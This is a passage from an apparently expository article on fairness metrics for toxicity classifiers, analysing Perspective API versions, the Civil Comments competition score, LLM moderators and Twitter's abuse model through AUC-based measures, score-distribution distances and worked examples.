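
With a small shift, only the AEGs move noticeably. Borkan and his colleagues slightly understate the effect of this shift when they say that a single threshold can still separate positives from negatives perfectly in both groups. A BPSN AUC of 0.99 means that about one pair in 100 is in the wrong order, and even one such pair rules out a perfect threshold.

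One can estimate how much this matters by assuming that the simulated curves are normal and equally wide. An AEG of 0.42 then implies a shift of about two standard deviations, as in the worked example. A BPSN AUC of 0.99 implies that each group's positives are on average about 5.3 standard deviations above its negatives, compared with 4 in that example. The best compromise threshold would misclassify roughly 5% of the subgroup's negatives and 5% of the background's positives. However, someone who looked only at the background would probably put the threshold halfway between its two means, which would flag about a quarter of the subgroup's negatives. A high BPSN AUC is therefore evidence that a tolerable common threshold exists, but not that anyone will choose it.

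With a large shift, the BPSN AUC falls to 0.76. Under the same assumption, even the best compromise threshold misclassifies about 31% of the subgroup's negatives and 31% of the background's positives. The AEGs rise only from 0.42 to 0.5, although the share of misordered pairs rises from 1% to 24%, so they are good for detecting a shift but poor for measuring how serious it is.

In the third simulation, the scores are shifted by the same amount, but the subgroup has many more positives than negatives. The values in the table do not change, whereas pinned AUC gave misleading results in this situation. Each new measure compares pairs made of one item from each of two sets, so the proportions do not affect its expected value, though the estimate is less precise when a set has very few items.

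The downward shift is a mirror image. The BNSP AUC falls instead of the BPSN AUC, and both AEGs become negative.

Low separability is a different fault, in which the scores of the subgroup's negatives have moved up and those of its positives have moved down. The two AEGs are therefore large and have opposite signs. The negative AEG of 0.48, read alone, could be mistaken for a strong upward shift. The subgroup AUC of 0.93 shows that the model does not fully separate positives from negatives within the subgroup.

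In the last two distributions, the subgroup's scores have the same centres as the background's but spread more widely around them. If the spread is modest and the subgroup's positives and negatives don't overlap, all five measures stay at or very near their ideal values. Borkan and his colleagues acknowledge this and recommend more sensitive measures to anyone who considers such a difference a problem. It could well be a problem for a website that acts only on very high scores, because more of the subgroup's comments would receive them.

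When the wide scores overlap, the AUCs fall to almost the same values as for low separability. Only the AEGs distinguish the two cases. They are near zero for the wide scores and near ±0.48 for the squeezed ones.

A wide spread of scores within a subgroup can lower its BPSN and BNSP AUCs even without a score shift. Borkan and his colleagues, summarising their results, attribute low values of these two measures to score shifts, and low subgroup AUCs to poor understanding within the group. Suppose that in the worked example the subgroup's means are 0 and 4, the same as the background's, but its standard deviation is 3. The BPSN and BNSP AUCs are then both 0.90, and the subgroup AUC is 0.83. The BPSN AUC is lower than the 0.92 produced by the shift of 2. A shift typically lowers one of the two cross-group AUCs and leaves the other high, so a contrast between them points to a shift.

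### The sign of the gap

Borkan and his colleagues also define the positive AEG as an area. For each threshold t, let x(t) be the true positive rate in the subgroup and y(t) the rate in the background. Plotting y against x for every threshold gives a curve, which follows the diagonal if the two rates are always equal. The definition is

Positive AEG = ∫₀¹ (y(t) − x(t)) dx(t).

They state as a theorem that this is equivalent to the probability definition, but the two have the same size and opposite signs. If the threshold is the score of a randomly chosen subgroup positive, the rate y is the share of background positives that score higher. Averaging this share over all subgroup positives gives P(b⁺ > s⁺), which is the integral of y. The integral of x is ½, so the area equals P(b⁺ > s⁺) − ½. In the worked example, the area is −0.42, while the probability definition gives 0.42.

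The negative AEG uses true negative rates instead of true positive rates. The true negative rate is the share of negatives that the classifier correctly labels as negative. An upward shift lowers this rate in the subgroup, so the area is positive and agrees with the probability definition. Because of the slip, anyone who calculated both gaps as areas would get −0.42 and 0.42 for a plain upward shift, which is very close to the pattern that indicates low separability in the table above. The published simulation results follow the probability definition, which is the safer one to use.

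### What a gap of zero guarantees

The AEG can be zero even when the subgroup's and background's distributions have different means, although according to the same paper a zero AEG means that they are identical. Suppose half of the subgroup's positives score 0.4 and the other half 0.9, while every background positive scores 0.5. A random subgroup positive outscores a random background positive exactly half the time, so the AEG is zero, but the means are 0.65 and 0.5.

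Equal means don't guarantee an AEG of zero either. *Retiring ΔDP* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which one group has four scores of 0.4 and one of 0.9, and the other has six scores of 0.5. Both groups average 0.5, but if all of these items were positives, the first group would have the higher score in only one comparison in five, giving an AEG of −0.3.

Zero means that an item from either group is equally likely to outscore an item from the other. For symmetrical distributions, such as bell curves, this is equivalent to the groups having equal means, which is probably why the claim looked right in the simulations. But scores that must lie between 0 and 1 often bunch up near one end, and then one can be true without the other.

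The paper's other results concern what Hardt and his co-authors call equality of opportunity, which requires equal true positive rates but not equal false positive rates. If it holds at every threshold, the positive AEG is zero. But a positive AEG of zero guarantees equal true positive rates only for at least one threshold between the extremes, and doesn't identify which one.

*Learning Fair Scoring Functions* (Vogel, Bellet and Clémençon, 2020) proves the more general result that two continuous ROC curves with equal areas must cross somewhere. The continuity requirement matters. In the example with scores of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, a threshold between 0.4 and 0.5 identifies half of the subgroup's positives and all of the background's, while one between 0.5 and 0.9 identifies half of the subgroup's and none of the background's. No useful threshold treats the groups equally, even though the AEG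 is zero.

Two groups can have equal BNSP AUCs but very different rejection rates in practice. In a hypothetical example, a bank lends to applicants whose scores exceed a threshold, and a positive is someone who would repay. People who would not repay have the same distribution of scores in both groups, and creditworthy applicants from either group are equally likely to outscore them, so the BNSP AUCs are equal. At a threshold of 0.85, however, the bank rejects 30% of the creditworthy applicants in one group and 60% in the other. The rates are equal, at 20%, only at a threshold of 0.72, which a cautious bank would not use because it would also grant loans to about a quarter of the people who would not repay.

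The same thing happened when Vogel and colleagues trained a model on real data to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. Without a fairness constraint, low-earning men were much more likely to outscore high-earning women than low-earning women were to outscore high-earning men. Training the model to equalise these two error rates worked on average, but high-earning women then tended to score above high-earning men, and low-earning men above low-earning women. These two differences offset each other when the error rates were compared.

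Their remedy is to compare the groups at particular points instead of by total area. They plot one group's positives against the other's, as in the curve that defines the AEG, and penalise the curve's distance from the diagonal at points chosen to cover the thresholds that matter in use. They do the same for the negatives. In the income model, penalties at just two points, 1/8 and 1/4, almost perfectly aligned the distributions across the range from 0 to 1/4, but noticeably reduced ranking accuracy.

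### Distances between whole distributions

Several standard distances compare the full distributions, which is useful when the thresholds that matter are not known in advance. With these distances, unlike with the AEG, a difference in one part of the range cannot cancel a difference in another.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance uses cumulative curves. A cumulative curve F(t) gives the share of items that score t or less. The distance is the largest vertical gap between the subgroup's curve and the background's:

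KS = maxₜ |F_s(t) − F_b(t)|

Among positives, F(t) is the false negative rate at threshold t, so the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest difference in false negative rates at any threshold. Among negatives, it is the largest difference in false positive rates. The AEG is the signed area between the curve of true positive rates described above and the diagonal, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the greatest vertical distance between the two.

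The Wasserstein distance adds up the gap over all thresholds:

W = ∫ |F_s(t) − F_b(t)| dt

The simplest version of the Wasserstein distance is the average distance that the scores in one distribution would have to move to reproduce the other. Han and his colleagues call the same quantity the "area between cumulative density function curves". When scores run from 0 to 1, it equals the average gap between the groups' rates if every threshold is equally likely. *Repairing Regressors for Fair Binary Classification at Any Decision Threshold* (Kwegyir-Aggrey, Cooper and colleagues, 2022) defines its measure, "Distributional Parity", as this average, and calculates it for true positive rates or false positive rates.

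A classifier two-sample test involves training a second classifier to predict which group an item belongs to from its score alone, then testing it on new items. If the predictions are no better than chance, the test has found no difference between the groups' score distributions. Otherwise, the AUC of the predictions shows how different the distributions are.

All five of Borkan's measures fail to detect a difference when, among items with the same true label, the subgroup's scores have the same mean as the background's but a wider spread. The table tests this case with a standard deviation of 1 for the background and 2 for the subgroup, and compares it with a simple upward shift of 2.

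| Measure, within one true label | Upward shift of 2 | Same mean, doubled spread |
|---|---|---|
| AEG | 0.42 | 0 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance | 0.68 | 0.16 |
| Wasserstein distance, in background standard deviations | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Two-sample classifier that uses only "higher" or "lower" (AUC) | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Two-sample classifier that can learn any pattern (AUC) | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The AEG is zero for the doubled spread because the subgroup's extra high scores are balanced by its extra low scores, so a random subgroup score is equally likely to fall above or below a random background score. The gap between the cumulative curves is largest about 1.36 background standard deviations above and below the common mean. For negatives, a threshold at the upper point would give false positive rates of 8.7% in the background and 24.8% in the subgroup. The difference between these rates, 0.16, is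 the distance between the curves at that point.

The two classifier rows show that the method depends on what the second classifier can learn. If it can only treat higher scores as more typical of one group, its AUC is 0.5 plus the absolute value of the AEG, so it fails in the same cases as the AEG. A more flexible classifier can learn that very high and very low scores both suggest the subgroup.

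None of these distances shows the direction of a shift. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance of 0.68 could come from an upward or a downward shift, and telling which requires an AEG or a plot of the curves.

The measures also differ in how they treat the scale. The AEG and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance depend only on the order of the scores. If every subgroup negative scores 0.02 and every background negative 0.01, the AEG is 0.5 and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is 1, the highest values possible. But the Wasserstein distance is only 0.01, and no threshold above 0.02 would treat the groups differently. The Wasserstein distance is more informative about practical effects in this case, but rescaling the scores changes it even when the ranking stays the same. *Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness via Optimal Transport* (2024), which uses both kinds of distance, accordingly treats the choice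 between them as dependent on the problem.

Comparing the Wasserstein distance with the difference in means shows whether the scores differ in only one direction. The two measures are equal if one group's cumulative curve is never above the other's, as in a pure shift, and the Wasserstein distance is larger if the curves cross. Han and his colleagues tested a model that predicts employment from US census data. The average predicted probabilities for men and women differed by 6.7 percentage points, and the Wasserstein distance, which is the area between the cumulative curves, was 7.1 points, so the difference was nearly all in one direction. They then trained a model with a penalty on the difference in averages. That difference fell by 94%, to 0.4 points, but the Wasserstein distance fell by only 54%, to 3.3 points, so much of the difference between the distributions remained.

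Averages can also hide score shifts that go in opposite directions for different labels. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) measures violations of equalized odds by averaging the signed differences between the groups' scores at each true outcome. In the simulation with low separability, the subgroup's negatives move up and its positives move down, so the two differences would partly or wholly cancel.

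### Keeping to one true label

Distances that combine positives and negatives are affected by different base rates, just as average scores are. Suppose the worked example has no shift, but 10% of the background's comments and 30% of the subgroup's are toxic. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between all the subgroup's scores and all the background's is then 0.19, and the Wasserstein distance is 0.8. These are about as large as the distances for the doubled spread in the table, where the model did treat the groups differently. Both distances are zero when computed on only the toxic comments or only the non-toxic ones.

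Combining the labels can also hide a shift. If the two groups' base rates are swapped and the subgroup's scores are 0.8 too high, the average score is 1.2 in both groups.

*Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextual coherent risk measures* (Dentcheva and Tian, 2026) states that, for any number of classes, an item's group should provide no further information about the prediction once we know the item's true label. This generalizes equalized odds and requires a separate comparison for each label.

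Much of the work on score distributions has a different aim. Han and his colleagues study demographic parity, which requires predictions to be independent of group whether or not the groups' true outcomes differ. Pooling the labels is correct for that purpose. *Fairness Through Matching* (2025) likewise uses Wasserstein and Kolmogorov–Smirnov distances for a strict form of demographic parity. Such results are not evidence of a score shift in the sense used here.

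*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) reports three of the measures for a model's predictions on income data. For Asian people and people of "other" race, the two-sample classifier had an AUC of 0.71, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov figure was 0.34 and the Wasserstein distance was 0.26. For "other" and Black people, the values were 0.63, 0.22 and 0.14. (The table labels the Kolmogorov–Smirnov column as p-values, but the numbers fall as the groups become more alike, whereas p-values would normally rise, so they look like distances.) The three measures rank the pairs in the same order. But they compare everyone in each group, so they can't separate real differences in income from different scores for people with the same income.

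*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes a variant in which the second classifier receives explanations of the model's decisions (how much each input contributed) instead of the scores. This variant can detect that a model uses the inputs differently for two groups even when its predictions for both have the same distribution.

In clinical decision support, *mFARM* (2025) uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare each subgroup's predicted probabilities with those of a base group. It averages the statistically significant distances and subtracts the result from 1 to get a fairness score. The formula does not separate patients by true outcome, so it isolates the model's behaviour only if the groups have the same mix of cases. It also counts non-significant differences as zero, which tends to raise the score when groups are small, because real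 differences are then harder to detect.

Pooling does more harm in training than in measurement. Suppose again that the model has no shift and that the base rates are 10% and 30%. A penalty that forces the two overall distributions to match would make any threshold flag the same share of both groups. If that share is 20%, the classifier must wrongly flag at least 11% of the negatives in the first group and miss at least a third of the positives in the second, which is the same kind of error that a score shift causes.

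Computing the distance separately for each label easily avoids this. *Wasserstein-based fairness interpretability framework for machine learning models* (2020) extended its measure to equalized odds this way, using a weighted sum over labels and groups. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives both a pooled penalty and one restricted to positives, but its training objective uses the pooled one.

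In *findr*, Medina-Olivares, Lessmann and Crook (2026) apply the version for both labels to credit scoring. Their training penalty is the Wasserstein distance between the groups' score distributions among people who defaulted, plus the same distance among those who did not. They prefer this to separate thresholds for each group because lenders change their thresholds as their budgets and appetite for risk change. They tested the method on simulated data for 10,000 borrowers, in which the groups differed mainly on one of six variables. As they increased the penalty, the groups' score distributions moved closer together within each outcome, and the model relied less on that variable while its use of the others changed relatively little.

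Kwegyir-Aggrey and his colleagues instead adjust the scores of an already trained model. They calculate a fully repaired score that has the same overall distribution in both groups. They then blend it with the original, choosing the amount of repair, from none to full, that minimises the average gap in true positive rates, false positive rates or both. When base rates differ, full repair may well overshoot, for the reason given above. The researchers also prove that the gap is a convex function of the amount of repair, so the best blend is easy to find because a search cannot get stuck in a local minimum.

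## Two versions of Perspective compared on templates and real comments

Perspective's first public toxicity model, TOXICITY@1, gave high scores to harmless statements about gay people. Jigsaw trained a later version, TOXICITY@6, with extra harmless texts, a repair that Dixon and colleagues had tested on the Wikipedia model. Borkan and colleagues applied their five measures to both versions, first on the template sentences and then on a large new set of real comments. The repair looks fairly successful on the templates but much less so on the real comments.

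### The template sentences

| Term | BPSN AUC, @1 | BPSN AUC, @6 | Negative AEG, @1 | Negative AEG, @6 | Positive AEG, @1 | Positive AEG, @6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.43 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| gay | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| lesbian | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| transgender | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| bisexual | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.07 | −0.05 |
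| black | 0.99 | 1.0 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| straight | 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.26 | −0.17 | −0.18 | −0.21 |

With TOXICITY@1, the BPSN AUC for "homosexual" was 0.43, which is worse than chance. A harmless sentence containing the word outscored a toxic sentence about some other group 57% of the time. Yet the subgroup AUC was 0.98, so the model could separate toxic from harmless sentences well when they all contained the word. This is close to a pure score shift. Pinned AUC had made the problem look much milder. For "gay", it was 0.87, while the BPSN AUC was 0.57.

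TOXICITY@6 ranked most of the pairs correctly, but the negative AEGs hardly changed. Harmless sentences containing "homosexual" still scored higher than other harmless sentences 95% of the time. Both results are possible because a harmless sentence can score below most toxic sentences but above nearly every other harmless one. A website with a fairly high threshold would therefore see far fewer false positives, while one with a low threshold could still flag many harmless comments about gay people and few about anyone else.

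Since the AEG levels off for large shifts, a small change in it can reflect a substantial improvement. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, the shift for harmless sentences would have fallen from at least 3.6 standard deviations to 2.3 for "homosexual", from 2.7 to 1.9 for "lesbian", and only from 2.9 to 2.7 for "gay". But the distance between harmless "gay" sentences and toxic sentences about other groups would have grown by about 1.2 standard deviations. On this rough estimate, most of the improvement for "gay" came from the new model separating toxic and harmless sentences better in general, so a shift of nearly the same size caused less overlap between their scores.

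Some gaps widened in TOXICITY@6, where harmless sentences containing "bisexual", "queer" or "black" ranked higher among harmless sentences than they had in TOXICITY@1, although they seldom outscored toxic ones. In both versions, sentences containing "straight" scored low, whether toxic or harmless. The BNSP AUC for "straight" was 0.94 in TOXICITY@1 and 0.98 in TOXICITY@6, so the older model would have been somewhat more likely to miss abuse of straight people.

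One group's shift can also lower another group's results. With TOXICITY@1, the BNSP AUC for "African" was 0.97, although both of its AEGs were close to zero. The background for "African" includes the harmless sentences about gay people, which outscored many toxic sentences. Their misordering rates of 57%, 43% and 33%, averaged over the 49 other terms, would lower the AUC by about 0.027, nearly the whole shortfall from 1.0. With TOXICITY@6, the BNSP AUC for "African" rose to 1.0, probably because the background had improved.

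### The Civil Comments data

The templates cover only the terms and sentences their writers thought of. For a more realistic test, Borkan and his colleagues assembled 1.8 million real comments. They came from Civil Comments, a platform that shut down in 2017 and left its public comments as an open archive, according to *Debiasing Personal Identities in Toxicity Classification* (Bikkanur and Zorian, 2019).

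Paid raters judged the toxicity of every comment. For 450,000 of them, raters also answered questions such as "What genders are referenced in the comment?" by choosing from a list. This identifies comments that a search for identity terms would miss, such as those about "same-sex marriage". The researchers used earlier models to select some of these 450,000 comments so that raters would see enough relevant ones, so they are not a random sample of what people wrote.

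| Comments that refer to | Number | Toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Anything (whole dataset) | 1,804,875 | 8.0% |
| Women | 53,429 | 13.7% |
| Men | 44,484 | 15.0% |
| Transgender people | 2,499 | 21.3% |
| Heterosexual people | 1,291 | 22.8% |
| Gay or lesbian people | 10,997 | 28.4% |

The toxicity rates depend on how one counts. Vaidya, Mai and Ning (2019), in *Empirical Analysis of Multi-Task Learning for Reducing Identity Bias*, report that 19% of the comments about gay or lesbian people are toxic, out of almost the same number of comments. The rates also vary over time. Khan (2023), in *Determination of toxic comments and unintended model bias minimization*, found a sharp rise in toxic comments about transgender people in July 2017 and suggests that Donald Trump's tweets about banning them from military service may have caused it.

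### What the real comments revealed

The groups with the worst results on the templates also had poor results on the real comments, but all the values were lower and varied more between groups. Comments about Black, gay and Jewish people showed the most bias towards high scores, and those about men, Christians and Asian people showed the least.

The signs of the AEGs had changed too. On the templates, both gaps were above zero for "gay", "homosexual" and "lesbian", as expected from an upward shift. On real comments, the negative AEGs still tended to be above zero, but the positive AEGs tended to be below zero. Borkan and his colleagues conclude that the models give harmless comments about identity higher toxicity scores. This is true but incomplete, because toxic comments about these groups also scored lower than other toxic comments. In the simulations, that combination indicated low separability.

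The models therefore seem to have two faults on real comments. The BPSN AUCs were generally lower than the BNSP AUCs, which suggests an upward shift in scores, and the low subgroup AUCs show that the models were also worse at telling toxic from harmless comments within these groups. A template like "I hate all ___" is easy to recognise as toxic whatever fills the gap. Real hostility towards a group is often less direct, and much harmless discussion of prejudice contains hostile words.

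TOXICITY@1 was most biased on comments of fewer than 100 characters. Its score distributions for toxic and harmless short comments about gay and lesbian people almost completely overlapped, and both lay on top of the distribution for other toxic comments. TOXICITY@6 gave the harmless comments lower scores, and results for short comments improved for most groups on most measures. Results across comments of all lengths changed little.

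The design of the repair explains much of this difference. Dixon and colleagues had found that the imbalance in the training data was greatest among short comments, so most of the harmless texts Jigsaw added were short. Longer comments had less bias to remove. The comparison also can't rule out that what the model learned from short texts did not carry over to long ones. Jigsaw called the results on real data "mixed" in slides hosted by Data Council, a conference organiser.

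Perspective did not improve at all on short comments about Black and Asian people, and Jigsaw had added no harmless texts about either group. That choice made sense given the Wikipedia data, where "black" was hardly more common in toxic comments than in others. But when Vaidya and colleagues compared comments about nine groups in Civil Comments, those about Black people were most often toxic, at just under 20%. A repair based on word counts from one website may well miss groups that people attack on another.

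### One score for a competition

In 2019 Jigsaw ran a public competition with the Civil Comments data on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests. More than 3,000 teams took part. To rank them, Jigsaw combined the measures into a single score, because the separate measures would have given 15 numbers for three groups, or 250 for fifty terms.

The score uses the overall AUC and the three AUC measures for nine identities: male, female, gay or lesbian, Christian, Jewish, Muslim, Black, white, and people with a psychiatric or mental illness. For each measure, a power mean M combines the nine values m₁ to m₉:

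M = ((m₁⁻⁵ + m₂⁻⁵ + … + m₉⁻⁵) / 9)^(−1/5)

The final score gives all four parts the same weight:

Score = 0.25 × overall AUC + 0.25 × M(subgroup AUCs) + 0.25 × M(BPSN AUCs) + 0.25 × M(BNSP AUCs)

An exponent of 1 would give the ordinary average. The exponent of −5 pulls the result towards the lowest values, which rewards teams for improving the groups their model handles worst. If eight identities have an AUC of 0.95 and the ninth has 0.60, the ordinary average is 0.91 and the power mean is 0.83. (Vaidya and colleagues print the formula without the outer exponent of −1/5, but the competition's code needs it to return a value on the same scale as the AUCs.)

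Even so, the low value reduces the final score only slightly. If everything else is at 0.95, one identity with a BPSN AUC of 0.60 reduces the score from 0.95 to 0.92. The reduction is the same if the 0.60 is a subgroup AUC or a BNSP AUC, so the score doesn't distinguish a model that flags too many harmless comments about a group from one that misses abuse of it. A shift too small to put toxic and harmless comments in the wrong order doesn't lower the score. The score also includes no AEGs, and no separate AUCs for Asian or transgender people, who are not among the nine identities.

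Bikkanur and Zorian's experiment shows how much the score can hide. They took two copies of BERT, a language model Google had already trained on a large amount of text, and trained each on the same number of Civil Comments. One copy was trained on an ordinary mixture of comments, and the other only on comments with little or no reference to identity. The competition scores in the last row below come from applying the formula to their published results for all nine identities.

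| Measure | Trained on a mixture | Trained without identity comments |
|---|---|---|
| Overall AUC | 0.970 | 0.973 |
| Subgroup AUC, gay or lesbian | 0.861 | 0.817 |
| BPSN AUC, gay or lesbian | 0.870 | 0.944 |
| BNSP AUC, gay or lesbian | 0.973 | 0.927 |
| Competition score | 0.934 | 0.936 |

The first model gave comments about gay people higher scores than it should have. The second had almost none of this shift, since its BPSN and BNSP AUCs were close together. However, it was worse at distinguishing toxic from harmless comments about gay people and would miss more of the abuse. Bikkanur and Zorian considered the first model better and concluded that a classifier needs to be trained on comments about identity. The second model has a slightly better competition score.

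The AUCs also depend on how the code calculates them. MLE-bench, a collection of Kaggle contests that OpenAI adapted for testing AI agents, includes a version of this contest that converts every prediction to 0 or 1 at a threshold of 0.5 before calculating the AUCs. The AUC of a yes-or-no prediction is the average of the true positive and true negative rates. In the worked example with a shift of 2 and a threshold of 2, this conversion would reduce the subgroup AUC from 0.998 to 0.75, so the model would seem to rank the group's comments poorly when it ranks them almost perfectly.

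### Studies of competing models

Vaidya and colleagues compared ten models on the competition data. The overall AUC ranged from 0.949 for logistic regression, a simple statistical method applied here to word frequencies, to 0.971 for their own network. The power mean over the nine identities ranged from 0.900 to 0.941, a spread about twice as wide, so the choice of model mattered more for comments about identity than for comments in general.

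They trained their network to predict both whether a comment is toxic and which identities it mentions, hoping it would learn to separate the two. They also gave each harmless comment about identity triple weight in training. This may account for some of the gain, because Zhang and colleagues had reduced the shift in the Wikipedia model by weighting alone.

Compared with the next best model, the power mean rose by only 0.8 percentage points, but the BPSN AUC rose by roughly 5–7% for comments about gay, Black, Muslim and Jewish people. Vaidya and colleagues describe their power mean as an average of subgroup AUCs only, which would leave out the BPSN AUCs and partly explain the difference. But they also say that the subgroup AUCs improved by around 3% on average, which is hard to reconcile with such a small rise in their mean.

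They also tested Perspective on 14 sentence templates filled in with six identity terms. It classified every sentence correctly at a threshold of 0.5, but harmless sentences about gay, lesbian and bisexual people scored higher than expected. This is consistent with TOXICITY@6, whose remaining score shift seldom causes errors on simple sentences.

Later work often takes simple averages over identity terms, and on balanced templates these averages remove the direction of a shift entirely. Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022), in *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists*, report average BPSN and BNSP AUCs for several hate-speech classifiers. For BERT on English sentences about women, both are 66.62%, and for their own method both are 75.18%. The averages match because, when every term has the same number of toxic and harmless sentences, both count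 the same pairs of sentences. For example, the BPSN AUC for "gay" compares harmless "gay" sentences with toxic sentences about every other term, and the BNSP AUC for "lesbian" includes the same comparisons between harmless "gay" sentences and toxic "lesbian" ones.

Attanasio and his colleagues proposed a training method that requires no list of identity terms. BERT builds its representation of each word from the words around it, and their method adds a penalty that discourages it from concentrating on only a few of them. The method raised the subgroup AUC from 71%, for BERT with no correction, to 80%. A rival method that uses a list reached 78%, but only 69% when terms were missing from the list. The new method didn't help in Italian, where every method they tested stayed slightly below 50%, no better than chance.

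Jigsaw's later models had trouble outside English too. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a single multilingual model, which Jigsaw began using for ten new languages in December 2021. Native speakers wrote templates in 12 languages, and the researchers used them to generate about 2 million test sentences. Most BPSN AUC values were above 0.7, but those for the Korean and Japanese words for "homosexual" were 0.5 or lower, about as bad as the first English model's value for the same term. Reducing the bias against a term in English evidently did little to reduce it in other languages.

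### The end of Perspective

Jigsaw is closing Perspective at the end of 2026. It says this is because AI has advanced and there is now less demand for a separate tool of this kind. It no longer accepts requests for access and offers no direct help with moving to another service.

Many researchers have used Perspective to measure toxicity, so its closure affects research as well as websites. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that use or study it. Researchers tested Perspective itself in 83 of these papers, and in another 140 they used its scores to study online discussion, filter training text for language models or evaluate those models' output.

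Jigsaw retrained the model without letting users choose a version or publishing a full record of the changes. Hartmann and colleagues recount that other researchers used a later version to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used collection of text fragments for testing language models. About 10,000 fragments changed from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 changed the other way, which cut the number of toxic fragments by 49%. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models in a well-known comparison. These are score shifts between versions rather than between groups. If a researcher scored one group's comments in 2018 and another's in 2021, the update alone could produce a difference between them.

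The lack of documentation also makes bias harder to explain. Jigsaw's researchers knew what was in the training data, so they could trace the lack of improvement for Black and Asian people to the texts they had added. Outsiders often could not trace bias to its source. For example, Hartmann and colleagues write that Perspective gives high scores to African American English, but that nobody outside Jigsaw can establish whether the annotators, their instructions or the choice of texts caused this.

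They are more concerned about developers using Perspective both to filter a language model's training text and to evaluate the finished model. Removing text that Perspective scores as toxic also removes harmless text about some groups. Evaluating the model with Perspective cannot reveal this loss, because the scores contain the same error.

Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets to preserve something for later study. Researchers will be able to calculate the AUC measures and the AEGs from these scores wherever a dataset labels toxicity and identity. But they won't be able to try new templates or swap identity terms, which is how Perspective's users first noticed the problem. Hartmann and colleagues also acknowledge that Perspective's faults are unusually well known partly because Jigsaw published so much about them. The lack of a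 comparable record for its closed competitors does not mean that they are any better.

### Language models as moderators

Many websites are replacing Perspective with large language models, either general-purpose or trained for moderation. Few researchers have applied the same measures to these models. One obstacle is that many of them return a verdict instead of a score, and a verdict alone is not enough to calculate a useful AUC or AEG.

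Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026), in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, calculated the competition's measures for three small open models, using comments that refer to identity. Their "Bias AUC", the average of the three power means, was 0.739 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.742 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.487 for Gemma-7B. The full competition score was almost the same for each model, which implies overall AUCs of about 0.75, 0.75 and 0.50. The models therefore did nearly as badly on the comments as a whole as on the comparisons between groups. Their main fault was that they separated toxic from harmless comments poorly, and Gemma ranked comments no better than chance. Logistic regression trained on Civil Comments had reached 0.949 in 2019, though on a different selection of comments.

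The study tested quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. Quantization changed the Bias AUC by less than 0.01 for Llama and Qwen, but Gemma's Bias AUC varied from 0.412 to 0.551 depending on the method. Al Hakim and colleagues report only the combined figures, so one can't tell whether quantization shifted any group's scores.

Commercial moderation services show larger differences between groups. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) audited several of them and reports an AUC of 0.869 for OpenAI's service on 50,000 Civil Comments, with a false positive rate of 17.1% and a false negative rate of 25.6%. The service's accuracy of 78.6% implies that about half of the sample was toxic. If only 8% of comments were toxic, as in the full dataset, the same error rates would make nearly three in four flags wrong. The services did best on content about women and tended to miss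 abuse of Asian and Latino people, Microsoft's service especially. However, the audit compared groups by pinned AUC, so unless the samples were balanced, some of the differences could come from unequal proportions of toxic comments.

Reclaimed slurs are a harder test because the word is the same whether the comment is friendly or hostile. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested four moderation systems and four general models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, on 300 posts that each contained one of three slurs. At least five members of the community concerned had judged each post. None of the eight reliably agreed with these judgments, and all did worst on language reclaimed by Black communities. The moderation systems were not consistently better or worse than the general models.

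Some of the systems take their rules from a written prompt, so a website could in principle correct such errors by explaining reclaimed language in the prompt. When Chance and Chang added definitions, the models' explanations changed more than their decisions did. The study cannot show a score shift, because every post contains a slur and there is no background for comparison. For some systems, it also counts any "unsafe" verdict as a judgment that the slur was hostile, although something else in the post might have triggered the verdict. But the results suggest that a model able to describe the difference between friendly and hostile uses of a word may still react mainly to the word.

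## Twitter's abuse model: small groups and sampling error

Jigsaw's researchers tested for bias with identity terms they had chosen in advance. In *A Keyword Based Approach to Understanding the Overpenalization of Marginalized Groups*, Yee, Schoenauer Sebag and colleagues (2022) instead used a Twitter model's mistakes to choose the words. Some of these words appear in few tweets, so the study also shows how reliable an AUC is when it is calculated from a small group.

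The model gave English tweets a score from 0 to 1 for "marginal abuse", meaning insults, malicious profanity and similar content that Twitter (now X) considered harmful but often left on the site. Twitter stopped recommending tweets that scored above a threshold to people who did not follow the author. It also used the scores to rank replies and to prompt people to reconsider a post. It did not delete tweets because of their scores, but a false positive reduced the number of people who saw the author's tweet.

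### Choosing words from the model's errors

The researchers took English tweets that annotators had labelled between April and August 2021 and identified the false positives, which were harmless tweets that the abuse model flagged at the threshold Twitter used for recommendations. They then trained a simple linear model to predict from a tweet's words whether it was a false positive. This model gives each word a weight, and a high weight means that the word is typical of false positives. Out of 6,313 words, they examined the 350 with the highest weights and grouped them by theme.

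Many of the 350 words, such as "gay" and "black", were already on Jigsaw's list. But the 350 also included reclaimed slurs, words such as "racist" that people use to object to abuse, names of countries and politicians, and swear words used for emphasis. A list of identity terms would have missed most of these. The method could also miss words, because it ignored any that appeared in fewer than one tweet in 5,000, and a small community's vocabulary could easily be rarer than that.

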